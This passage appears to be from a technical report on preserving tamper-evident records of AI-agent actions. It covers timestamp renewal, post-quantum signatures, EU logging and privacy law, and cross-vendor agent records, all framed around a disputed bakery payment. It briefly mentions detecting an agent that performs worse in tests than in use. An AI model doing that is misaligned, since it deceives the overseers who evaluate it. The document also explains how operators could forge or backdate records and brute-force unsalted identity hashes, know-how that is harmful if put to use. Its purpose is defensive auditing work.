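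If a key leaks, the bakery needs the revocation notice, which gives the date from which the key is suspect, and either a timestamp token or a timed receipt from before the leak. Emirdag limits the damage by requiring operators to replace their signing keys at least every 12 months and register each replacement in the agent's chain. Over seven years that produces at least seven keys, and the archive needs the public half of each.

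A weakened signature algorithm is more dangerous than a leaked key because an attacker can compute private keys from public ones for every firm that uses the algorithm. No revocation notice warns people that this has happened. If the transparency service and the time-stamping authority use the same algorithm, their receipts and tokens become forgeable at the same moment as the record. The bakery is protected only if, before the attack was possible, it obtained a time-stamp token that relies on a different algorithm that is still sound.

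Hash functions weaken too. A signature covers the hash of a message, so if two records have the same hash, a signature on one also fits the other. In 2017, researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding such a pair, called a collision, is much easier than finding a match for a record somebody else has already written, so a stranger can't use collisions to replace an old record. But the operator writes its own records, so it could prepare two versions that share a hash, one with "none" and one with "owner", register either, and decide in court which to show. The remedy is to hash the original record again with a stronger function. Somebody must have saved the complete record for this, because the new hash can't be computed from the old one.

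Finally, the key's owner may disappear. If the software firm goes bankrupt and its web domain lapses, whoever buys the domain can publish a new key as bookkeeper.example. By then, the bakery should have saved the firm's real public key and evidence that it belongs to the firm, such as a certificate or a signed contract containing the key, with a timestamp on both.

### How a timestamp token fixes the date

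The usual format for a timestamp token comes from RFC 3161, an IETF standard published in 2001. For the bakery, the exchange works like this:

1. The bakery's archiving program hashes the operator's signature and sends the hash to the authority with a random number.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for the named hash function. The standard forbids it to name the requester in the token.
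3. It signs a token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number, the policy it follows and the random number.
4. The program checks the token at once. The hash and random number must match, and the authority's certificate must permit its key to sign timestamps and nothing else.

Later, the accountant compares the token's time with the validity period of the operator's certificate. If the operator revoked the certificate, the token must be older than the revocation.

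The program has to send a hash of the signature, because a timestamp token over the payload alone shows only that the text existed at that time, and somebody could have signed it years later. The IETF has defined places in a COSE message for both kinds of token, and a token over the signature goes in the unprotected header.

According to Help Net Security, the Python library Asqav signs with ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant scheme, and uses RFC 3161 tokens, which are timestamps signed by a timestamping authority. The date is only as secure as the authority's signature. If the authority signs with RSA, a forger in 2036 with a large quantum computer could forge the token, even though the agent's signature would still be secure.

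The authority's key can also expire, leak or become too weak. RFC 3161 therefore recommends that users get a new timestamp on an old token while the token can still be trusted. It also mentions getting tokens from two authorities as protection against theft of one authority's key. It does not specify a format for a series of renewals.

### Renewing the evidence

Evidence Record Syntax, which the IETF published as RFC 4998 in 2007, provides that format. An archive puts the objects it protects in a Merkle tree and gets one token for the root, so each object needs only its path and a copy of the token. RFC 4998 has two kinds of renewal.

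An archive renews a timestamp token when the token's certificate is about to expire or its signature algorithm is weakening. The archive sends a hash of the old token to a timestamp authority with a stronger key and receives a new token, which shows that the old one existed before anyone could forge it. The archive doesn't need the payment records for this, and it can put thousands of old tokens in one hash tree and renew them all with one new token.

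Timestamp renewal can't repair a weak hash function, because *T*₁ still refers to the record by its old hash. The archive then has to carry out a hash-tree renewal. With *d* for the exact bytes of the record, K for the new hash function and *A* for all the earlier tokens with their paths, it computes

*v* = K(K(*d*) ‖ K(*A*))

and gets a new token over *v*, or over the root of a tree that contains it. The first part ties the record to the new hash function, and the second brings the old dates along. Had the archive hashed only *d*, the new token would prove that the record existed on the day of renewal and nothing about 2026.

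This second renewal requires the whole archive. One million records a day for seven years, at 5 KB each, come to about 12.8 TB. A program that reads and hashes 500 MB a second would need about seven hours, so the work is modest if the records are in one place. Renewal is harder if, for privacy, the transparency service received only hashes of the payment records. The service can re-hash the operator's signed statements, but each statement still refers to its payment record by the old hash, so the bakery would have to renew its own copies of the records before the old hash function failed.

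SCITT puts receipts in a transparent statement's unprotected header, so attaching a new receipt in 2031 changes the file's bytes and hash. An archive should keep one copy of the statement unchanged and store later receipts beside it. The later receipts don't replace renewal, because they don't cover the earlier ones.

### European archive signatures and preservation services

The European standards body ETSI defines four signature levels based on these steps. The basic level, B-B, contains the signature and the signing certificate. B-T adds a timestamp. B-LT adds the certificates and revocation data that a later verifier will need, and B-LTA adds an archive timestamp over all of it, which the holder can renew repeatedly. ETSI defines the levels for several formats, including PDF, XML and JSON. A plain SCITT statement with a receipt doesn't correspond to any of these levels, and it lacks the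 revocation data even if the receipt includes a time.

ETSI also has standards for companies that handle renewals. TS 119 511 sets requirements for long-term preservation services, and TS 119 512 defines how customers' software communicates with them. A service can store the data, hold it only until the evidence is ready, or store nothing and return the evidence to the customer. The third model suits the bakery's confidential payments, but the bakery then has to notice when a renewal is due and request it. A service that stores the evidence can monitor the strength of the algorithms and renew the evidence for all its customers at once.

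EU courts also presume that a timestamp from a qualified provider, one that national supervisors have approved, has an accurate date and that the data haven't changed, so the software firm would have to prove otherwise. The US standards institute, NIST, offers no close equivalent. NIST (2025) withdrew its 2009 recommendation on establishing when somebody made a digital signature, after a consultation that received one comment, which supported withdrawal.

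### Record 41 from 2026 to 2036

Suppose the dispute over the flour payment doesn't reach court until 2036. An archive working for the bakery could have kept the evidence verifiable as follows. The dates after 2026 and the weakness in SHA-256 are invented.

| Date | What the archive does | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2026 | Puts the signed record and its receipt in the day's tree and gets token *T*₁ over the root, signed with RSA | If the firm's key leaks first, a thief's version and the original look equally good |
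| 15 September 2026 | Saves the certificates, their revocation status, the service's public key and its registration policy, and adds them to the next tree | The authority may stop reporting on an expired certificate, so nobody can rule out an earlier revocation |
| March 2027 | Gets *T*₂ over *T*₁ from an authority with a post-quantum signature | If forging RSA becomes possible first, the earliest date the archive can prove moves from 2026 to the day of the renewal |
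| Autumn 2031 | Gets *T*₃ over *T*₂, because the certificate behind *T*₂ expires in early 2032 | Standard software rejects the chain, and the bakery must show by other means that the authority's key was still good |
| 2033 | Re-hashes the record and all earlier tokens with SHA3-512 after a serious advance against SHA-256, and gets *T*₄ | The chain fails RFC 4998's checks, and an expert has to argue that a collision found in 2034 can't change a hash fixed in 2026 |

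In 2036 the accountant works backwards:

1. Check *T*₄ with a key that is valid in 2036.
2. Hash the record and the earlier tokens with SHA3-512 and follow the path to the value in *T*₄. They all existed in 2033.
3. Check that *T*₃ was valid in 2033, *T*₂ in autumn 2031 and *T*₁ in March 2027, and that *T*₃ and *T*₂ each contain the hash of the token before.
4. Follow the SHA-256 path from the record to the root in *T*₁. The record existed by the evening of 14 September 2026.
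5. Check the operator's signature against the certificates and revocation data saved the next day.

The harm from renewing a timestamp late depends on which deadline was missed. If the certificate expired first, saved revocation data or an expert can often fill the gap. But if an attacker could already forge the old token before the new one existed, the old token no longer proves its date. Other evidence must then support that date, such as a tree root that the bakery's insurer saved in 2026 or a token from a second authority that used another algorithm.

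### The end of today's signatures

The first renewal after 2026 is required. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that quantum computers would be very good at breaking RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, although current ones are too weak to break any key in real use. ES256, the algorithm on record 41, uses the elliptic curve P-256. A future break matters more for an archive than for a login, which is over within seconds, because a forger in 2036 can still benefit from forging a signature dated 2026.

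In August 2024, NIST published two replacement signature standards: ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for retiring the older, quantum-vulnerable algorithms. NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A US executive order requires post-quantum signatures in certain important federal systems by the end of 2031. None of this binds the bakery's software firm, but suppliers of signing hardware and software tend to follow NIST.

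The phaseout dates will probably move earlier. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified AI-driven discoveries threatened encryption. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the discoveries to unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA and two other US offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish a faster timetable but has not yet given new dates.

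The P-256 curve seems to be the main worry. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that it intends to stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys in Chrome from 15 March 2027. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), thinks the discoveries have partly weakened a family of curves that includes P-256, but sees no sign that the browser makers believe a practical break exists today.

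Emirdag's profile allows only ES256 for signing records. Replacing the key each year, as the profile requires, doesn't help if the curve is weak. An operator that started using the profile in 2026 would need a revised version to change algorithms. The COSE registry already has identifiers for all three strengths of ML-DSA, so a SCITT statement can have ML-DSA-65 in its header where record 41 has ES256. But every verifier's software must support the new algorithm before the operator switches.

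### What larger signatures cost

Post-quantum signatures are much longer. One million records a day for seven years make 1,000,000 × 365 × 7 = 2.555 billion records, each with one operator's signature:

| Signature | Bytes each | Total over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| ES256 | 64 | 164 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 6.2 TB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 8.5 TB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 11.8 TB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 20.1 TB |

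NIST slides by Regenscheid (2026) list ML-DSA-87 signatures at 4,595 bytes, which was their length before NIST finished the standard. Each record's receipt also contains a signature from the transparency service. Since the service signs one root for a whole batch, an archive can store that signature once for all records in the batch.

The operator could protect its old ES256 records by signing them all again with ML-DSA-65, which would take 2.555 billion new signatures and 8.5 TB. Alternatively, it could build a tree of each day's records with one token over its root. Even at 30 KB per token, including a post-quantum signature and certificates, 2,555 tokens would take up 77 MB. If the archive already has daily tokens with older signatures, it can put all 2,555 in one tree and renew them with a single new token. The proof for any one record then needs 20 hashes to reach the day's root and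 12 more to reach the new token, about 1 KB in total. The archive can recompute these paths from the stored records and tokens on request.

The saving matters little, because 8.5 TB fits on one large hard disk, which a firm with a million agent actions a day can afford. A better reason to prefer timestamps is that re-signing produces weak evidence. A signature made in 2031 shows only what the firm was willing to sign in 2031, after the bakery had complained. Re-signing also requires the cooperation of the firm, which may no longer exist, whereas anyone who holds a copy can get a timestamp.

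Once forging ES256 signatures is practical, a timestamp on a new one shows when it existed but not who made it. Operators therefore have to switch algorithms for new records before then, and renew the timestamps on past records.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice problems, all discovered by an internal Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers had expected nearly exponential growth.

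Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that ML-DSA is not broken. At the sizes in the standard, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, IT-Administrator's German report on the assessment, adds that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44, the weakest version.

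The same report explains why the new algorithm's advantage, which grows quickly in theory, has so little effect on ML-DSA. The algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks that make up a lattice get larger, but every version of ML-DSA uses blocks of the same size, 256. The stronger versions just use more of them.

CIRG nevertheless thinks it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, and leaves open whether improvements will make the real standard easier to break. Anthropic reported lower long-term confidence in structured lattices. In a statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. These positions are compatible. An operator that stays with ES256 out of caution about ML-DSA keeps the algorithm that needs far fewer quantum resources to break and that browser makers are already abandoning.

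*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, had already reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a later post-quantum signature standard. HAWK was not in production use, but two advances within five months are a reason not to depend on one kind of mathematics for records that people must still be able to trust in 2046.

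### Where hash-based signatures fit

Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, which is hash-based. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, a researcher for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said the results vindicated plans to use only hash-based signatures. Using only hash-based signatures would be excessive for agent records, because SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long and slow to make, which is a burden for a busy agent that signs every action.

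Signature overhead is negligible for a party that signs rarely, such as a time-stamping authority that signs one root a day for each customer, or a transparency service that signs a root every few seconds. Every Merkle proof already fails if its hash function fails, so signing the root with SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme, adds almost no new mathematical risk if it uses the same hash function. Quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Regenscheid's slides, NIST will continue to approve symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of classical security.

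An older hash-based scheme, LMS, has shorter signatures and has had a COSE identifier since 2020. It is riskier to operate because the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. If restoring a signing server from a backup causes it to reuse a key, an attacker may be able to forge a signature. LMS can suit one carefully managed device that signs roots, but not a hundred parallel copies of a bookkeeping agent.

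CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and recommends the highest security level each application can support. In the storage example, using ML-DSA-87 instead of ML-DSA-65 adds about 3.4 TB. Signing every record with a hybrid is awkward in SCITT because a COSE_Sign1 message holds only one signature, so the operator needs either an algorithm that combines both signatures into one value or two statements about the same record.

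In a simpler arrangement, the operator signs each record with ML-DSA, and an outside authority signs the daily root with SLH-DSA. If somebody breaks ML-DSA in 2034, they can sign a false record in the operator's name, but they can't place it under a root that the authority signed in 2028. The accountant can still accept the operator's signatures from 2028, because the authority's hash-based token shows that they existed before the break.

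### Changing algorithms without reopening old fraud

NIST (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. SCITT's headers can identify a new signature algorithm or tree type. But the only standard tree type requires SHA-256, so a service operator who wants to stop using SHA-256 must wait for a new standard type or define their own.

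Algorithm agility can also help a forger. Suppose the accountant's software in 2036 accepts whichever algorithm the header names, so that old records still verify. An attacker who can forge ES256 signatures could write a new record backdated to September 2026 and name ES256 in its header. The software should keep a list of the last acceptable date for each algorithm, and compare that date with a renewed timestamp, never with the time the issuer wrote in the record.

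That last date is hard to set when an attack is secret. Outsiders don't know exactly what the discoveries behind the NSA's warning make possible or when somebody first made them. If it later emerges that a few people could forge P-256 signatures by a certain day in 2026, the accountant will have to move the ES256 cut-off back to that day. Record 41 would remain verifiable if its token predates the new cut-off. An archive that waited for the public announcement before getting its tokens would have tokens dated too late and no way to get earlier ones.

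## How long the law requires records to be kept, and what it requires to be deleted

Some rules set a minimum period for keeping records of what an agent did, while data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. An append-only log makes it easy to keep records but hard to delete the personal data in them. An archive that keeps record 41 verifiable until 2036 may therefore also keep someone's personal data for longer than the law allows.

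### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants and scoring credit, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk", but that is true only of agents put to those uses. Paying a bakery's suppliers isn't a listed use, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to log record 41.

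Suppose the software firm also rents the bakery an agent that screens job applicants. In the Act's terms, the firm is the provider and the bakery is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and the Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for the deployer. Each must keep only the logs it controls. If they are all on the firm's servers, the bakery has none to keep and depends on the firm for them.

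A firm must keep the log for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Even so, if the agent rejects an applicant in January and the applicant sues in September, the firm may already have deleted the log, believing this was lawful.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers change agents often, so the exemption may not last long. However, it is unclear under the regulation whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for some Annex I products if other EU product law gives equivalent protection.

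Article 12 does not require signatures, hash chains or any other protection against tampering. An ordinary text file that the firm can edit can satisfy the article's wording if it records the right events automatically. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, but mainly as a defence against outsiders, not against the firm that owns the log.

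Vendors' documents often suggest that Article 12 requires more than it does. Emirdag summarises it as "tamper-resistant logging". Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, a template for users of its agent-governance software, cites Article 12(2) as the basis for keeping audit logs for three years, but that paragraph sets no period. In Help Net Security, a developer of the signing library Asqav concedes that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log someone could alter without detection has no value as evidence. That is too strong, because the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion learned a great deal from unsigned transcripts, though they had to trust OpenAI for them.

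Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft. DIN, the German standards body, now gives it a 2026 edition number on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. A companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support Article 12 directly. Its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, lists 28 May 2026 as the date it went out for comment and 30 May 2027 as its publication date, six months before the first logging duties apply.

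The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for storage, retention, log protection and privacy, but they all fit on one page. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements, so log protection may depend more on that document. Firms that buy a signing product today because "the AI Act requires it" are doing so before either the law or the standards require it.

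### Financial rules are older and stricter

Financial firms must keep records of their trades whether a person or an agent places the order. Emirdag points to two sets of rules. In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In Europe, MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR, apply to investment firms.

| Rules | Minimum period | Protection against changes |
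|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Six months | None specified |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Six years for core records such as daily trade records and ledgers, three for others such as order tickets | Storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or a full audit trail of every change |
| MiFID II and MiFIR | Five years for orders and transactions | Corrections and the earlier contents must be visible, and no other alteration possible |

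The European duty to keep records for five years is in Article 25(1) of MiFIR. Emirdag instead cites Article 25(1) of MiFID II, which concerns the knowledge of financial advisers.

Signed records could help a broker meet the integrity requirements, but the broker would have to keep the records' content as well as their hashes. The SEC's audit-trail option requires the broker to be able to recreate an original record after someone changes or deletes it.

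The AI Act requires financial institutions that run high-risk systems to keep the logs with their other financial records, so the longer retention periods can apply. Neither set of trading rules applies to the bakery, but tax law covers its payments. In the Netherlands, for example, a business must keep its accounts for seven years.

### Deletion from a log that cannot delete

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as they need it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, including when it is no longer necessary. The AI Act does not change these duties, and its six-month minimum retention period does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

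Record 41 is mostly about companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect, although the owner's name on an approval would be personal data. Wage records are a clearer case. Suppose the agent also pays the bakery's staff, and record 58 contains an employee's nine-digit national identity number. The employee leaves and asks for erasure. The bakery can refuse while tax law requires it to keep the payment details, or while it needs them for a legal claim. But a duty to keep accounts doesn't automatically justify a second copy at a transparency service, and it no longer justifies the bakery's own copy once the last retention period ends.

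The service can't remove record 58 from its Merkle tree without changing the root, but it can delete the record's content and keep only the leaf hash, which is all that the proofs for other entries need from it. If the log holds full statements, auditors can no longer repeat the signature check on record 58 after the deletion. Closing logs by date, as certificate logs do, also helps with scheduled deletion, but it doesn't help an employee whose deletion request is granted while the log is still in use.

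Emirdag's draft makes the company that runs the transparency service responsible for erasure. But it also forbids the service to delete an admitted record and requires storage that can't be overwritten, so the company has no permitted way to erase one. Each record has a retention label, with named periods ranging from one to seven years, but the labels are informational and don't trigger deletion. Microsoft gives a sample configuration that locks audit logs for 1,095 days and advises that erasure requests be "balanced" against retention. Under that configuration, a log can't be deleted on day 200 even if the balance favours the employee who requested erasure.

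Operators therefore need to decide what goes into the log before they write the first entry.

### Recovering an identity number from its hash

Logging only a hash of the personal data doesn't protect an identity number, because the number is short enough to guess. Nine digits allow one billion combinations. To recover the number in record 58, an attacker hashes 000000000, then 000000001, and so on until the result matches the logged hash. Trying every combination takes 100 seconds at ten million hashes a second, which an ordinary computer can manage, and a good graphics card can finish in under a second.

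Many numbering systems leave even fewer combinations to try. Only one combination in eleven passes the check rule for Dutch citizen service numbers, which leaves about 91 million. An attacker can also hash every combination once and keep the results. A table of all one billion nine-digit combinations, with a 32-byte hash and a four-byte number for each, takes up 36 GB and lets the attacker look up every identity number in the log almost instantly. Even without the table, anyone can see which records concern the same employee, because identical numbers give identical hashes.

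Emirdag has a mechanism for this kind of data, the redaction receipt. Before signing, the operator removes a sensitive value and leaves a note in its place. For the wage payment it might look like this:

```
field_path      payee.national_id
original_hash   SHA-256 of the nine digits
policy_id       payroll-privacy-2
timestamp_ms    time of the redaction
```

The receipt fails the test because it has no field for a random value. The search above therefore recovers the number, and an attacker can use the field path to see which kind of number to try. Emirdag writes that the hash lets "authorised parties" check the original value, but anyone who obtains the record can do so. Signed records never contain raw personal data, as claimed, but this gives little protection when the data are short.

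The profile also requires a service to reject any payment record that lacks a redaction receipt, so the operator has to redact something and log its unsalted hash even when the payment contains nothing sensitive.

A signature has a similar weakness. Anyone with the operator's public key and the signature on a short record can guess the record's content and check each guess against the signature until one verifies. Deleting the content while keeping its signature therefore doesn't hide a guessable value.

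### Salts, keys and redaction

The repair is a salt, a long random value that the operator mixes in before hashing. For an identity number *v* and a random 32-byte salt *s*, the operator logs

*c* = H(*s* ‖ *v*).

The attacker now has to guess the salt as well, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so trying every identity number no longer helps. The entry still binds the operator, because substituting another number would require finding a hash collision. To prove the number to an auditor, the operator reveals *s* and *v*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. To erase it, everyone who holds *s* and *v* destroys their copies. The hash *c* stays in the log, so the Merkle tree is unchanged.

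The salt must be secret and different for every value. If record 58 included its own salt, the attacker could run the 100-second search with that salt. Websites store password salts next to the hashes to defeat prepared tables, which this search doesn't need. If the operator used one secret salt for everybody, it could not erase one employee's data without losing the ability to prove everyone else's. With a separate salt for each field, the bakery can also show its insurer the amount of a payment without revealing who received it. SD-JWT, an IETF format for digital credentials, already works this way.

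Alternatively, the operator can log the data in encrypted form and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. Until then, anyone with the 32-byte key can recover the content from the log, which protects it from accidental loss. The keys take up little space. With one key per payment, 20 payments a day for seven years need 51,100 keys, or about 1.6 MB. But copies of the encrypted data may survive for decades, and they become readable if someone kept a key or breaks the cipher.

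Encryption also may not commit the operator to one text. With AES-GCM, a very common method, a dishonest operator can construct one encrypted message that decrypts to different texts under two different keys. In a dispute over record 41, the operator could produce whichever key gave "approval: owner". The operator should therefore log a salted hash of the text beside the encrypted version, and destroy the salt together with the key.

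Leaving the value out is the simplest method and best fits the duty to minimise data. The agent's payroll record probably doesn't need an identity number if it has the bank's payment reference. The risk is that the operator decides what to leave out, so the contract should list the fields the operator may omit, and approval should not be one of them.

### Whether a hash is personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed a similar conflict in draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It held that encrypted or hashed personal data are still personal data, and that technical impossibility does not excuse ignoring people's rights. It preferred keeping personal data off the chain, so that deleting what is stored elsewhere can make the remaining entry anonymous. The EDPB's predecessor warned in 2014 that a hash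 can be reversed by someone able to try every possible input.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data may be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned comments labelled with random codes, not hashes in a log, so applying it to agent records takes some inference.

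On that reasoning, an unsalted hash of an identity number is personal data for practically anyone who holds it, because they can reverse it. A salted hash is personal data for the software firm while the firm has the salt, but perhaps not for a transparency service that has no realistic way to get it. If every copy of the salt and the number is gone, the hash by itself probably identifies nobody. However, the firm can't prove that every copy is gone, and a log entry usually contains more than a hash.

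### What the headers reveal

Emirdag acknowledges that a record's header exposes the agent's name, the time and the sequence number even to someone who can't see the payload. A supplier that receives record 41 on 14 September and record 641 on 14 October can work out that the bakery's agent took 600 recorded actions in 30 days, or 20 a day. If the rate falls to ten a day the next month, the supplier may guess that business is bad before it offers the bakery credit. The times can also show when a self-employed person works and when they are on holiday.

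Headers can also reveal trading partners, even when the payload is salted. A subject such as "payment-to-molen-flour" names the partner directly. Even if the names are meaningless, an observer can infer that a bakery and a flour supplier do business if the bakery's agent logs an action every Monday at 10:32:07 and the supplier's agent logs one a second later.

The service also can't easily erase the header afterwards, because nobody can recompute Emirdag's chain hash without the time and the agent's name. It is better to give each agent a random name from the start and keep the list of real names somewhere the operator can delete it. Emirdag also advises services to restrict access to headers as strictly as to payloads. Delaying entries and submitting them in batches would obscure the timing, but the profile allows only 300 seconds between capture and submission.

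### Evidence from hashes alone

If the software firm destroys the only copy of record 41 and its salt, the log still shows that the firm registered something on 14 September, but not the amount, the payee or the words "approval: none". A firm that expects to lose a dispute has a good reason to delete records promptly and claim it did so to comply with privacy law. The bakery can prevent this loss of evidence by keeping its own copy of the record and the salt, which together restore the full evidence, and by telling the firm in writing to preserve the rest as soon as a dispute seems likely.

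Hashes are more useful when two parties hold them. In the email example from Zhao, the mail gateway computes its own hash of every attachment, and the auditor can match it with the agent's hash without opening the file. The auditor can't use this match to check a rule about content, such as a ban on disclosing anyone's identity. Salting makes matching harder, because the bank can't compute the firm's salted hash of the payment from its own records unless it has the salt. The two have to share the salt for each payment, and both then have to destroy it.

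A practical record for the bakery would therefore leave some fields readable to authorised parties, such as whether the payment exceeded the limit and whether anyone approved it. It would use salted hashes for names, account numbers and identity numbers. An auditor could still test the 1,000-euro rule after the firm had destroyed the salts, but the test would be only as reliable as the firm's own entries.

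The operator should also log each deletion. Microsoft advises recording what was deleted, when and by whom, but keeping that record for only one year. That is too short for a payment that may be disputed for longer. A signed deletion statement in the transparency log would last as long as the log, and a court could use it to check whether the firm destroyed the cryptographic salt on the agreed date or only after the bakery complained.

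## What records shared between vendors would require

Every record so far came from one company. When agents from two companies interact, both operators record the same event, and their records may disagree.

The flour on invoice 2217 is such a case. On 7 September 2026 the bakery's agent ordered it from the sales agent of the mill, Molen Flour, which runs on another model and another harness. The mill delivered 200 sacks at 24 euros each, and a week later the bakery's agent paid the 4,800 euros in record 41. The bakery maintains that its agent ordered only 20 sacks, for 480 euros. Both companies signed and logged their records on the morning of the order, and both records verify:

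| | The bakery's record | The mill's record |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Tool call, `place_order` | Message from a customer's agent |
| Time | 08:15:02 UTC | 10:15:04, no time zone |
| Order number | PO-88 | SO-5120 |
| Goods | 20 sacks | 5,000 kg |
| Receipt | From Microsoft's service | From an RFC 9162 log |

An auditor must first establish that the two records concern the same order. They have no number in common and their times look two hours apart, so the auditor has to guess that the mill's clock shows Dutch summer time and that a sack weighs 25 kg. The guess is safe if the mill received only one order that morning, but not if its agent takes an order every second.

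### What a mismatch or a missing record establishes

If both companies had recorded 20 sacks, the mill would clearly have delivered too much. Matching records would be strong evidence because the companies want opposite outcomes, but they wouldn't show that the bakery's owner had approved the order.

A mismatch shows much less, because the auditor can't tell from the two records alone what caused it. The bakery's harness may have recorded what the model proposed and then sent something else. A program in between may have converted the units wrongly, the mill's agent may have misread the message, or one company may have falsified its record before signing it.

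Signed messages can settle much of this. If the bakery's gateway signs every order and the mill keeps the signed message, the auditor can read the quantity signed with the bakery's key, and the mill can't have forged it. If the mill signs a confirmation that includes the hash of the order, neither side can later attach that confirmation to a different order. Each company should therefore keep both messages and record their hashes.

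Suppose the mill has a record of the order and the bakery has none. The bakery's agent may have ordered by a route its recorder didn't cover, somebody else may have used its login, or the mill may have invented the order. Zhao treats a missing entry as proof of a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for that period.

The auditor has to compare the records in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did. Looking up the bakery's orders in the mill's records tests whether the orders the bakery recorded took place, and looking up the mill's orders in the bakery's records tests whether the bakery left any out. These properties are called occurrence and completeness in ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao cites.

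The consultancy QuadX AI compared agent records with 11 UK financial and data-protection obligations, and IETF (2026) slides from the SCITT working group's July meeting summarise the result. One of the rules gives firms eight weeks to resolve a complaint, and QuadX considers a missing record of the resolution more telling than an existing one. That is reasonable where a rule requires the event by a deadline. But the bakery has no obligation to buy flour, so a missing record of an order means little unless the contract requires both sides to record every order.

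Having two companies record each order makes omissions less likely. If each company independently missed one order in 100, both would miss the same order once in 10,000. But their failures may not be independent. If both companies want to hide an order, neither will record it.

### A common format for agent conversations

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz and colleagues propose a single format for whole agent sessions. They set seven goals. The record should match the actual conversation, and its structure should be general enough for most agents. Hardware attestation should provide evidence of how the recorder worked, and SCITT should make the record auditable afterwards. Investigators should be able to detect anomalies, such as an agent that performs worse in tests than in use. The format should also work across vendors and help companies comply with record-keeping rules.

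The first goal is out of reach for a file format, as Birkholz and colleagues in effect concede later in the draft.

The data model looks like this, with many optional fields left out:

```
verifiable-agent-record
  version, id
  recording-agent      the program that wrote the record
  session
    session-id
    agent-meta         the model and its provider
    entries
      message          from the "user" or the "assistant"
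      tool-call        tool name and input
      tool-result      output, status, error flag
      reasoning        readable or encrypted text
      system-event     such as a change of permissions
```

In the bakery's record, the flour order would be a tool call whose input includes the quantity, 20 sacks. The mill's reply would be a tool result, and the two entries could share a call identifier. In the mill's record, the same order would be a message from the "user", because the draft uses that type for both people and other agents. So the order would have a different type in each record even if both companies followed the format.

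The format requires a text timestamp to include its offset from UTC, which would fix the time-zone problem, but timestamps on entries are optional. It wouldn't fix the units problem, because a tool's input can have any structure. It also has no field for the other company's session or record. Vendors can add their own fields, but the bakery's vendor and the mill's vendor would probably choose different ones.

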